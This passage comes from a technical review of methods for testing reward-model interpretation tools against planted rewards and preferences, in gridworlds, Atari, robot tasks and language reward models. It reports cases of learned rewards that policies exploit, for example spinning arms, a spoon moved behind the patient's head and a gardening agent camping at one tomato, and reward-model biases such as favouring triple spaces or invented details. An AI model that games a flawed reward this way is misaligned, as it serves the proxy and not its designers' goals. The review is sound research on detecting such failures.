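| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
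| Two goals, agent covers one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent covers one | 1 | Large negative number |

The first two results confirm the guess. The third shows that the guess was incomplete, since the simple rule would give 0 no matter how many goals were visible. The network seems to subtract more from its output when more goals are visible.

The tools had found the learned reward, which differed from the planted one. A grader who used only the code as an answer key would have marked "no visible goal means 1" as wrong and accepted "rewards reaching the goal", which anyone could have guessed from the game without examining the network.

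Michaud and colleagues then tested the same network in a version of the game with a goal in each corner. The code gives a reward of 1 for reaching either goal. The network's outputs were about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative the rest of the time. Both outputs were lower than before, but reaching a goal still received a higher output than not reaching one. Policies trained on these outputs earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the code.

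This was lucky, and the learned reward would have failed under a different change to the game. The researchers describe an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. The learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, and the agent would earn nothing under the true reward.

The researchers call their methods conservative because the methods flag many changes in output that don't affect behaviour, such as a change of scale. By contrast, swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the numbers, but it changes what the policy does. They also warn against the opposite mistake of trusting a reward because the tools found nothing wrong with it.

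### The score on the screen

In the Atari experiments, the networks received the game's four latest frames, and the researchers used occlusion maps to see which regions mattered. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, the most important region was usually around the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it was the score display.

The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it in the same frame as the reward, so a network can detect the reward from a change in the digits. Breakout updates it one step later, which is too late to help. Breakout therefore serves as a rough control, because its score was also on the screen but the maps didn't single it out. Removing the score confirmed what the maps showed in both games. The Breakout network's outputs stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's became much noisier.

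The researchers also trained some policies on the true reward and others on the learned one, each for 10 million steps, and measured every policy's return under the true reward.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
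| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

Seaquest's learned reward did better relative to the true reward without the score than with it, though Seaquest should have suffered most if noisier outputs meant worse training. These are single figures without error ranges, and removing the score also hurt the policies trained on the true reward, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But they don't suggest that a large change in a reward model's outputs predicts a large loss in the policy's performance.

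*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) had already used masks to map which parts of the Breakout screen affected a learned reward, and found a different pattern. Most of the effect came from the remaining bricks, and some from the ball and paddle. That network was trained on rankings of play, which may explain the difference. A network that predicts the reward in each frame needs the ball's position, but one that only compares stretches of play can count the missing bricks. If this explanation is right, the same few lines of code planted two different rewards, depending on the form of the training data.

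### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used the predefined rewards of three simulated robot tasks to label 52,326 pairs of runs per task, then trained reward models on the labels. The models predicted unseen comparisons very well, but two of the three policies trained on them almost always failed. In the two-goal game, by contrast, the policies were good even though the reward outputs were wrong.

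| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Bad luck in training the policies can't explain this, because the learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones. In the reaching task, the failing policies averaged 45.0 and the successful ones averaged 3.4.

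Saliency maps helped explain the failures. The learned reaching reward increased slightly with the speed of the arm's joints, because fast movement and high reward were correlated in the training data. The policy folded its arm and spun very fast, which took it far outside that data. In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The learned reward instead used the signed difference in position, which gives the same ranking as long as the spoon stays in front of the face. Lower differences scored higher, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored higher than feeding the patient.

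Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the misused input was relevant. Hiding a relevant input, the food, from the reward model reduced success from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it.

The coded reward also allowed Tien and colleagues to calculate EPIC distances. As with the Mirage reward, the result depended on which situations they measured them on. Reward models trained on noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than models trained on clean ones when measured on the situations used for training, but further from it on the situations that the policies reached.

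*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds a short written reason to each comparison in the training data, indicating which feature decided the choice. This significantly reduced reliance on features that merely accompany the preferred behaviour.

### Reward models built to be readable

Tien and colleagues used their maps to explain failures that the policies had already exposed. Ideally, an interpretation would expose the problem before anyone trains a policy. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, tried to achieve this by replacing the usual network with a small decision tree. Each branching point sends an input x to the left with probability

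$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}+b)\big)$$

where training adjusts the weights **w** and the offset b, and β controls how sharp the decision is. The input ends up at a leaf, which holds a reward. Because the probabilities change smoothly, the whole tree can learn from ordinary preference data.

The first test used CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. The coded reward was 1 if the pole was within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. The training runs came from random behaviour, and the pole usually fell long before the cart got near the edge, so the comparisons contained little information about the track limit.

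The tree had only three branching points, so Kalra and Brown could plot all its decisions. It had learned to reward a small pole angle, but no branch clearly captured the limit on the cart's position. A policy trained on the tree still scored a perfect 200, the same as one trained on the true reward. When the cart started at the edge of the permitted range, that policy scored about 8, while the one trained on the true reward scored 172. The researchers call this silent misalignment, because nothing goes wrong until the conditions change. An ordinary network trained on the same data had the same fault, scoring about 21 from the edge, but nobody could have seen this by looking at the network.

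The method also revealed errors in reward trees for Atari games, using traces that order game states by how the tree routes them. The Breakout tree, trained on the same preference data as the 2019 network, rewarded missing bricks, but there was no evidence that the tree detected a ball hitting a brick. The Beam Rider tree gave no reward for states in which the player had just destroyed an enemy ship. Destroying a ship causes a yellow flash, but so does losing a life, and the tree seems to have failed to distinguish the two. Policies trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without ever firing.

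To trace a reward to a few decisions, researchers have to use the single most likely leaf, but in the Atari games, averaging over all the leaves gave the best results. Even with averaging, the typical score in Breakout was 29, compared with 49 for the ordinary network, and in Beam Rider it was 95, compared with 255. Larger trees were also harder to read. A tree with four levels of branching learned a reward based on handwritten digits almost as well as a network did, but Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how the tree routed the digits.

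### Simplifying a reward before reading it

A different approach keeps the network and rewrites its output in a form that people can read. Michaud and colleagues had found that general-purpose tools respond to differences with no effect on behaviour, and potential shaping is a major source of these. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search all the shaped versions of a learned reward r for the simplest one:

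$$r' = \underset{\hat r\,\sim\, r}{\arg\min}\; J(\hat r)$$

The symbol ∼ means "equal up to potential shaping", and J is a cost that should be low for rewards that are easy to understand. No single cost can capture this, so they propose two:

$$J_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(r_t)\big] \qquad J_{\text{smooth}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(r_t - r_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the transition at step t, and f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). The sparsity cost favours rewards that are close to 0 almost everywhere, which lets a reader concentrate on the few exceptions. The smoothness cost favours rewards that change little from one step to the next, which makes the trend easier to follow. Gradient descent adjusts the potential of each state until the cost stops falling. This method needs only the reward's outputs, so it works on any reward model.

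In the corridor from the previous section, the original rewards were 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for moving to the middle and 0 for moving back. Shaping changed them to −4, 4.5 and −5. Their average absolute value rose from 0.33 to 4.5, so a search for sparse rewards would move away from the shaped version.

In this tiny example, however, the search would choose a reward with a smaller average size than the original. With potentials of 0.9 at the start and 1 in the middle, both forward moves earn 0 and moving back earns −0.19, for an average size of 0.06. This reward is easy to read ("don't turn back") and leads to the same best policy. A scoring rule should accept it as equivalent, even though it isn't the one the researcher planted.

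Jenner and Gleave recovered rewards close to the originals in 10 × 10 grids. One reward was 1 at a single goal square and 0 elsewhere. Another favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They disguised both by shaping them with the distance to the goal, with the negative of that distance, and with random potentials. The shaped versions were very hard to read, and both cost functions removed most of the disguise. The result for the diagonal path is more impressive because that reward isn't sparse to begin with.

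The results were much worse for rewards that networks had learned from data. The researchers trained one set of networks on preferences generated from the planted rewards and another with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward to distinguish expert demonstrations from the behaviour of a policy that is learning at the same time. Simplification made the goal somewhat easier to see in the preference-based rewards, but they still looked very noisy. The AIRL rewards were even further from the planted ones.

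Jenner and Gleave interpret the remaining noise as real error in the learned rewards. Their best evidence comes from mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They shaped the true reward in several ways and ran the same search, which removed two simple kinds of shaping, leaving only a constant. If the learned rewards had differed from the true one only by shaping, the search should have removed that shaping too. It simplified them but left noise, which suggests that the networks had learned something not equivalent to the planted reward.

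This argument is fairly convincing, but some of the noise could come from an imperfect search, since a third, more complicated shaping of the true reward became much simpler without disappearing. The error may also be harmless in practice. A broader definition of equivalence might remove more of the noise, but the simplified reward might then lead to a different policy if the environment changed.

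Some real errors may arise because people often reward progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a constructed example, that when people judge states by how useful they are, standard reward learning recovers a mixture of reward and usefulness, and that the best policy for this mixture is severely misaligned.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar failure in a small gardening game. The code rewards the agent for watering each tomato once, but the learned reward is given whenever the agent enters a square with a tomato. A policy trained on the learned reward stays at one tomato forever. Shaping couldn't cause this, because it subtracts about as much reward when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent entered. So no search over shaped versions of the learned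 reward could recover the planted one.

### Explaining a reward with pairs of runs

The handmade inputs were the most informative part of Michaud and colleagues' study, but someone had to think of each one. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) describes a method that generates comparisons automatically. Each comparison shows two short runs that start in the same state and then diverge, along with the average reward the model gives to each. A reader can then ask which difference in behaviour caused the difference in reward.

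Their game is set in a burning building with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher. The code gives a reward of 10 for each rescue and 1 for each step spent using the extinguisher. The researchers trained an expert policy on this reward, recorded 1,000 of its runs, and used AIRL to learn a reward from them. They then produced explanations of the learned reward.

They judged each pair by a weighted sum of six criteria. A good pair has a large difference in reward, but the two runs are otherwise similar. It differs from earlier pairs, starts at a moment when the choice of action matters, shows behaviour that the reward would plausibly encourage, and is short. The researchers compared three ways of finding such pairs:

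- **Tree search** tries many possible continuations from each point in a run and explores the promising ones further. It had the best average quality, 1.44, but took about 15 seconds per pair.
- **Deviate and continue** makes three moves that depart from the original run and then follows the policy. It scored 1.32 and took 5.5 seconds.
- **Random** pairs scored 1.10 and took 0.04 seconds.

To measure whether the pairs were informative, Wehner and colleagues used a small neural network as a stand-in for a human reader. They described each run by 46 features, such as the number of people saved, and trained the network on 800 pairs to predict each run's average reward and the difference between the two. They then correlated its predictions with the learned reward on unseen pairs.

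The stand-in did best with pairs from tree search and significantly worse with pairs from deviate-and-continue. Its correlations were much lower with random pairs. But no correlation was above 0.60, which corresponds to explaining about 36% of the variation in reward. The best method also depended on which model was the stand-in. With a simple linear model, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4, and deviate-and-continue did better than tree search.

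Even these modest figures may overstate how well the method works, because the 46 features already included rescues and time on the extinguisher, the two things that the code rewards. A human reader would have to notice them. The researchers tested only one learned reward and no human readers. They also note that the learned reward was noisy and often gave different values to apparently similar situations, which would limit any explanation of it.

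This test judged the explanations against the learned reward and used the code only to produce the demonstrations. Errors that the network made in learning therefore did not count against the tool. But the test does not show whether the explanations would help anyone notice where the learned reward differs from the code, which is the main reason to inspect a reward model.

Similar methods now exist for language. He et al. tested their explanations of one reward model by adding and removing the suspected features. Both edits changed the score in the predicted direction in 48% of cases, compared with 36% for explanations from GPT-4o.

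### What small worlds allow

In a small environment, researchers can compare the learned and planted rewards in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) recovers a reward from the best policy in a 16 × 16 grid. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 means identical up to scale), and its best policy chose the same action as the original policy in 94% of squares. The two policies differed in about 15 squares, which a researcher could check one by one.

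*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots the learned reward against the true one for every combination of state and action. The learned rewards matched the true ones less closely in a firefighting task than in a road network, but they still ranked runs much as the true rewards did. Such a complete plot isn't possible for a language reward model, because there are far too many possible responses.

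Small worlds also make hypotheses easy to test. Removing a goal block changes nothing else in the picture, and a researcher can list most of the rules that a network might have learned. A tool that works under these conditions may still fail on text, where it is much harder to edit one feature without changing others and there may be thousands of plausible rules. Failure in a small world is more informative than success because the conditions are so favourable. Michaud and colleagues found that several other well-known methods for finding important inputs, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, performed poorly even in these conditions.

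Recent work uses language models to write the recovered reward as a program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model examples of expert and random behaviour and prompts it to write Python code that scores the expert states higher. The language model then receives the states that its code scored incorrectly and revises the code, and the best versions are kept for the next round. In BabyAI, a set of small maze tasks, eight expert runs per task were enough to produce code that scored every expert state above every random one.

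That is a weak test of recovery because random behaviour is easy to tell apart from success. If random runs rarely open any door, code that rewards opening the wrong door could pass. Policies trained on the recovered code usually matched those trained on the true reward. When one reward had to cover many tasks, they succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward. But in a new task that required opening a matching door, they succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the true reward.

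The lower rate could mean that the code was missing a condition, or that it was correct but gave the policy too little guidance during training. A researcher can check whether the condition is missing by comparing the recovered code with the original, whereas the two explanations would be hard to tell apart with a neural network. Sapora and colleagues found that too little guidance was the problem in another task with two doors, and fixed it by asking the language model to add rewards for progress. The approach is less suited to complex inputs, and it struggled with a simulated humanoid robot. The researchers suspect that the language model had trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe the robot's state. They consider neural networks better suited to learning rewards from images.

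## Controlled experiments with preferences planted in language data and reward scores

No short program can score the overall quality of a written answer, so researchers who work with language plant simpler preferences. They label pairs of responses using a few rules, or add a fixed bonus to a working reward model's scores. Some build a misleading correlation into the test data to check whether a tool wrongly identifies it as a preference.

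### Recovering written rules from labels

The simplest test leaves out the reward model. A researcher labels pairs by a known rule and asks a tool to state the rule, so nobody can blame a failure on a network that never learned it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, built such a tool. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts from the judgments and looks for the list. It tries to find the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

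$$\text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

$p_o$ stands for the original labels and $p_M(c)$ for the labels a language model M produces when it follows c. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two labels match.

The algorithm gives a language model one labelled pair at a time and has it propose rules that might explain the choice. It uses two prompts, one neutral and one stating that the annotator was looking for bad responses, because a single prompt rarely produced rules about both good and bad traits. It then groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A language model applies every remaining rule to every pair and votes for one of the responses, or for neither if the rule isn't relevant. The algorithm drops rules that get more pairs wrong than right or apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect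 ones. In the planted tests, the top five rules became the constitution.

Findeis and colleagues built three datasets of 30 pairs, each with three rules and ten pairs per rule. The "orthogonal" dataset uses preferences that language models should not generally share or oppose: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The labels in the "aligned" dataset favor truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the "unaligned" dataset reverses those labels. The researchers ran the algorithm six times on each dataset with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. For comparison, they asked the same model to choose the better response without a constitution.

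| Dataset | Agreement without a constitution | Average agreement with the recovered constitution | Range over six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 38% | 87% | 73–97% |
| Aligned | 100% | 92% | 83–100% |
| Unaligned | 0% | 84% | 73–100% |

The comparison without a constitution works as a control. On the aligned dataset, the model matched every label without one, so the 92% agreement is not evidence of recovery. Even the high agreement on the unaligned dataset, which looks the most impressive, doesn't show that the algorithm recovered three separate rules, because the single rule "choose the worse response" would match all 30 labels.

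The orthogonal dataset is a better test because a constitution needs specific principles about pets, colours and ice cream. A perfect rule about one of these would get ten pairs right and leave the other 20 to chance, for an expected agreement of 67%. Constitutions with one principle averaged 52%, those with three averaged 75%, and those with ten averaged 90%.

The algorithm chose its principles using the same 30 pairs that the researchers used to measure agreement, so high agreement could be due to luck, and someone has to read the principles to rule that out. If 100 unrelated rules each picked winners at random, the best of them would typically match about 22 of the 30 labels, or 73%.

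### What the recovered principles contain

Findeis and colleagues published the constitutions with the highest, median and lowest agreement. On the orthogonal dataset, all three include a principle about choosing the response with a cat, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The best one also names lemon ice cream. The median one includes a preference for "a citrus flavor option", and the worst mentions lemon and raspberry without specifying which is preferred. Grading by searching for the word "lemon" would fail the median constitution and pass the worst.

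The paper probably describes the colour rule backwards. It gives the rule as green over blue, but the best constitution contains two principles that favour blue. If green had won all ten colour pairs, a judge following those principles would have got all ten wrong and matched at most 20 of the 30 labels. This constitution matched 29, so the labels probably favour blue. A grader who trusted the published description would have marked a correct recovery as a failure.

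On the unaligned dataset, the best constitution covers all three reversed rules. It favors a dismissive tone, minimal help and inaccurate information. It also favors wrong details about the US capital, which must have come from one particular pair in the data. The median and worst constitutions omit the rule about false information, even though it decided a third of the labels.

Agreement can stay high despite such omissions. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles contrary to a language model's usual preferences may elicit an "opposite persona", which also reverses the model's choices on pairs that the principles don't cover. In that case, agreement overstates how much of the planted objective the principles contain.

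Agreement can also understate how well a method recovered the planted preferences. The researchers reversed the labels of human preferences from the AlpacaEval dataset, had GPT-4o write constitutions from 65 pairs, and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o reached 66% agreement when it followed these constitutions, up from 27% without them. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39% with the same constitutions, up from 36%, so the difference came from the model applying them.

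Much of the method's success comes from testing the proposed principles. When the researchers skipped the testing and filtering and chose proposed principles at random, average agreement fell from 87% to 52% on the orthogonal dataset and from 84% to 31% on the unaligned dataset. A language model evidently proposes many principles that don't explain the labels.

The same tool also works on ordinary preference data, but the results are harder to interpret. In AlpacaEval, the rule "choose the response with a numbered list" applied to only 12% of the pairs and matched the human choice in 73% of those. Findeis and colleagues warn that quite different constitutions can fit a dataset equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show that the annotators used the rule.

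### Checking that the labels carry the rule

Labels that correctly follow a planted rule can also follow several other patterns. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a preferred answer that cites primary sources but is also clearer and longer than the rejected one. A reward model trained on such pairs might learn to reward length instead of citations to primary sources.

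Their method builds pairs of responses around a written criterion and checks whether the criterion accounts for the preference. It generates prompts where the criterion might matter and collects 20 responses to each from a range of models. A judge that sees the criterion scores each response from 1 to 10 for compliance with it. A "blind" judge, which doesn't see the criterion, scores the same responses for overall quality.

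The researchers then ask whether the criterion makes any difference to quality on a given prompt. They separate the responses that scored above 7 for compliance from those that scored below 7, and compare the blind judge's average scores for the two groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}^{\,+}_{\text{blind}} - \bar{s}^{\,-}_{\text{blind}}}{s_p}$$

The denominator $s_p$ is the typical spread of blind scores within the groups. They keep a prompt only if d is between 0.5 and 2. A lower value means the criterion barely matters for that prompt or its effect is hidden by noise. A higher value suggests that the contrast is trivial, such as an answer in the wrong language, or that d is high by chance because there are too few scores.

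A prompt can pass while some of its pairs still differ mainly in other ways, so the researchers also calculate an attribution ratio for each pair:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

Here $\Delta_A$ is the difference in compliance and $\Delta_B$ is the difference in blind quality. Suppose one answer beats another by 6 points on citing sources and by 3 points on quality. The ratio is 1, and the pair passes. If the gaps are 2 and 5 points, the ratio is 0.4, below the cutoff of 0.6, and something other than citing sources probably explains most of the preference.

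Wang, Lu and colleagues tested the checks by training language models on the selected pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.7% on an instruction-following benchmark before training. It scored 29.7% after training on randomly chosen pairs, 31–32% with pairs chosen by either judge alone, and 35.0% with the full method. On a Chinese legal benchmark, random pairs lowered the score from 41.3 to 33.4, while the full method raised it to 47.9. Each figure comes from a single training run.

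These results show that the selected pairs make better training data, but not that the criterion explains the labels. The ratio compares the sizes of two gaps, so it can't show that they have the same cause. If an answer has sources and is also twice as long, the ratio can be 1 even if the blind judge responded only to the length. Both judges were the same language model with different prompts, so they may miss the same things. Replacing the blind judge with three other models on 50 pairs gave similar rankings, which reduces this concern a little.

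The method keeps only prompts on which the criterion goes with better answers, so a researcher planting a flaw would have to adapt it. To plant the list bonus from earlier sections, the researcher would keep pairs in which only one response has a list and the blind judge rates the two about equally. Creating such pairs by editing doesn't guarantee that the responses differ only in the list. Wang, Lu and colleagues cite an earlier method based on minimal edits in which the intended and actual differences overlapped by only 43%.

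Searching the finished dataset for other patterns that predict the labels would also help. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this search for text classifiers. A language model writes short pieces of code that test for surface patterns, such as a certain word. The researchers can then run the code on every example, keep the patterns associated with a label, and check the association on separate data.

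A pattern can be associated with a label in the data without a trained model using it. To test whether a model does, Ravuru and Srivastava edit the pattern out of a text, keep the correct label the same, and measure the change in the model's prediction. On a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, this confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for one classifier but only 6 for another. On film-review sentiment, it confirmed none. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search for associations, without the editing step, on preference data for reward models. If a similar search of planted labels found length as well as lists, the researchers who planted them would know that an interpretation tool might report either one.

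### Searching for features that a reward model likes and a judge dislikes

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about labels by adding the planted preference directly to a reward model's scores. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) did this in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* to test part of an automatic search for undesirable preferences.

The search deals in attributes, which are features of a text that someone can describe in words and check for, such as "contains a list". A language model rewrites responses to create counterfactual pairs with and without an attribute A. Its bias strength is the average difference in reward:

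$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y_{A=1}) - R(x, y_{A=0})\big]$$

A second language model judges the same pairs. The win rate, J(A), is the share of pairs in which this judge prefers the response with attribute A, counting ties as half. The researchers call A a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. For example, the preference for lists is a bias if adding a list raises the reward by 0.4 on average but the judge prefers the version with the list only 30% of the time.

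To begin the search, six open language models respond to prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the responses. Another language model receives several responses to the same prompt with their scores and suggests features that might explain the differences. The researchers reverse the scores first, so when this model explains a low score, it is actually explaining a high reward. This steers it towards undesirable features. They also don't tell it that they are looking for reward model biases, because it might then just repeat known biases.

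The algorithm then tests the proposals by adding each attribute to sampled responses and measuring R(A) and J(A). It discards the weakest candidates and selects those closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. A language model writes four variations of each selected candidate, and the process repeats with new prompts. The main runs tested 320 candidates per topic over five rounds. Using the same budget for one large round of proposals gave worse results, although the researchers compared the two approaches only once.

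Candidates that pass every round then go through a stricter test on new prompts, with rewrites by three models from different companies. This should catch some cases in which the score changed because of how one particular model tends to rewrite text.

### What the recall test measured

To find out whether the search misses biases, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted three preferences that a simple text-matching program can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. They used one reward model in both roles and altered its scores in opposite directions:

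$$R_{\text{model}} = R(x,y) + b\,A(y) + \varepsilon \qquad R_{\text{judge}} = R(x,y) - b\,A(y) + \varepsilon'$$

A(y) is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 otherwise, b is the planted bonus, and ε and ε′ are Gaussian noise of adjustable size a. The noise represents every other feature that might affect a score. Because both versions start from the same reward, only the planted attribute makes their scores differ systematically.

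In one experiment, the researchers kept the bonus for "Sure" and similar openings fixed and increased the noise. The language model still proposed relevant attributes even when the bonus was far smaller than the noise. In another experiment, they varied how common the attribute was in the responses by choosing different combinations of attribute and topic. The success rate was highest when the responses included substantial shares with and without the attribute.

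To explain the second result, suppose the language model receives eight responses at a time. If 2% of all responses contain a list, about 85% of these groups contain none, so nothing in them would suggest a rule about lists. If half of all responses contain one, more than 99% of groups include responses with and without lists.

Each data point in these experiments comes from only ten trials. A success rate of five in ten has a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 76%, so the results support general trends but not precise rates.

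The test also covered only the proposal step, and counted a success whenever a relevant attribute was among the suggestions. The full search could do worse by discarding a correct proposal, or better if a variation reached an attribute that the first proposals missed. The tests of *Inverse Constitutional AI* showed how much a set of proposals can differ from the set that survives checking.

Success at a very low signal is weak evidence that the model used the scores. When the noise is much larger than the bonus, the scores contain almost no information about how a response opens, so a model that relied on them should fail. The model may have proposed "starts with 'Sure'" simply because such openings are conspicuous. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy likewise conclude that the proposals aren't strictly limited to attributes that separate high scores from low ones.

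The paper doesn't describe a control without the planted bonus. To measure how much the bonus contributed, the researchers could set b to 0, keep the responses the same, and count how often the language model still proposed the attribute.

This matters less for the biases the full search reports, because measuring R(A) should filter out an attribute that has no effect on the reward. A more informative recall test would run every step twice, with and without the bonus, and count how often the attribute passed the final validation.

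Adding the bonus outside the network also limits which tools the design can test. The reward model's weights and activations are the same whatever the value of b, so a probe or sparse autoencoder cannot detect the bonus, and only tools that work from the scores can recover it.

### The biases found in Skywork-V2-8B

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy then ran the full search on Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. After a manual check, they had 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 had statistically significant effects for both the reward model and the judge. An effect counted only if it held for at least two of the three rewriters.

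The strangest of the ten was a preference for three spaces between words. It came from a chain of variations that began when one sampled response happened to contain a typo:

| Round | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

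The reward model penalized the first two attributes, so neither was a bias, but variations on them led to one. The sampled responses on this topic almost never contained triple spaces. The recall test suggests that the proposal step would have missed an attribute this rare, and the search found it only in the later rounds.

On new prompts asking for political opinions, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3, depending on the rewriter, while the judge preferred the altered response only 2% of the time. The effect depended heavily on the topic. It was +2.4 for people seeking support for a conspiracy theory and −3.7 for requests to draft a workplace email. It was positive in 13 of the 20 topics, so a tool that reported only "rewards triple spaces" would be wrong about the other seven.

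The effect of adding a list also depends on the prompts. It changed the reward by 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts, but by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. Anyone who planted a list bonus of 0.5 in a model like this and tested it on how-to questions would mostly measure an existing preference.

Some descriptions were also too narrow. On questions about made-up events, the search found a preference for short, unsourced quotations attributed to a named official. The researchers then wrote a broader attribute by hand, covering invented details that aren't obviously false. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.5, and the judge preferred them only 16% of the time. If someone had planted this broader preference, a grader would have to decide whether "invented quotations" was close enough to count as recovering it.

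When no preference has been planted, the judge also decides which preferences are undesirable. One of the ten biases is a preference for suggesting that believers in conspiracy theories see a mental health professional if the topic is distressing them. The judge usually preferred the response without the suggestion, but reasonable people could disagree. In one published example, the original response is "I can't help with that", and adding the suggestion lengthens it from 5 words to 18. Some of the extra reward may therefore be for a longer or less abrupt reply.

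### Rewriting twice

Such side effects are a problem for any method that relies on rewritten text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, try to cancel them out by rewriting each response twice. They want to estimate the average treatment effect, which is the expected change in reward when one attribute changes and everything else stays the same:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

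Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same response with and without the attribute. Simply comparing the average rewards of responses that have the attribute with those that don't can mix in the effects of other attributes. For example, if the positive film reviews in a dataset also have fewer typos, the difference in average reward reflects both sentiment and typos.

Comparing each response with a rewrite removes that problem but introduces another, because language models tend to correct typos even when instructed to change nothing else. RATE therefore compares the rewrite with a second rewrite made from it. If the original has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. The language model produced both rewrites, so both should have its usual corrections.

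In one of the paper's examples, a film review full of typos begins with a vowel and gets a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with a consonant but also corrects the typos, and the reward rises to −5.6. A second rewrite makes the review begin with a vowel again, and the reward stays at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0, which is far more plausible.

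Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's definition calls for rewriting both sides of a pair, but they generally used the original response as the version without the attribute because most of their attributes were rare in the sampled responses. Using three rewriters protects against one model's peculiar habits, but not against habits that all three share.

Reber and colleagues tested their method by planting correlations in real data. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel and gradually increased the share of misspelled words. The opening letter itself should have almost no effect on the reward, regardless of the number of typos. As typos increased, simple averages and single rewrites gave increasingly negative estimates of the letter's effect, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to 0.

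A second test used a sentiment classifier as a stand-in for a reward model, since its output should depend on sentiment and not on length. The reviews were selected so that long reviews rose from 50% to 100% of the positive ones and fell from 50% to 0% of the negative ones. The simple average changed a lot as a result. Single rewrites gave estimates near 0 that drifted downwards, and double rewrites gave a stable estimate near 0.

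In a third test, the researchers measured the effect of helpfulness on a working reward model while increasing the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in the data. Nobody knew the true effect, but it shouldn't depend on which examples they selected. The simple average grew with the correlation, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant.

In all three tests, the researchers planted the correlation in the evaluation data and left the reward model unchanged. The tests therefore show that RATE avoids certain false alarms, which the recall test by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy didn't show for its method. They don't show that RATE recovers a real effect of known size. Adding a bonus b to the reward of every response with a list would partly check this, since the estimated effect of lists should rise by exactly b. But that would mainly test whether the rewriter adds and removes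 lists when asked.

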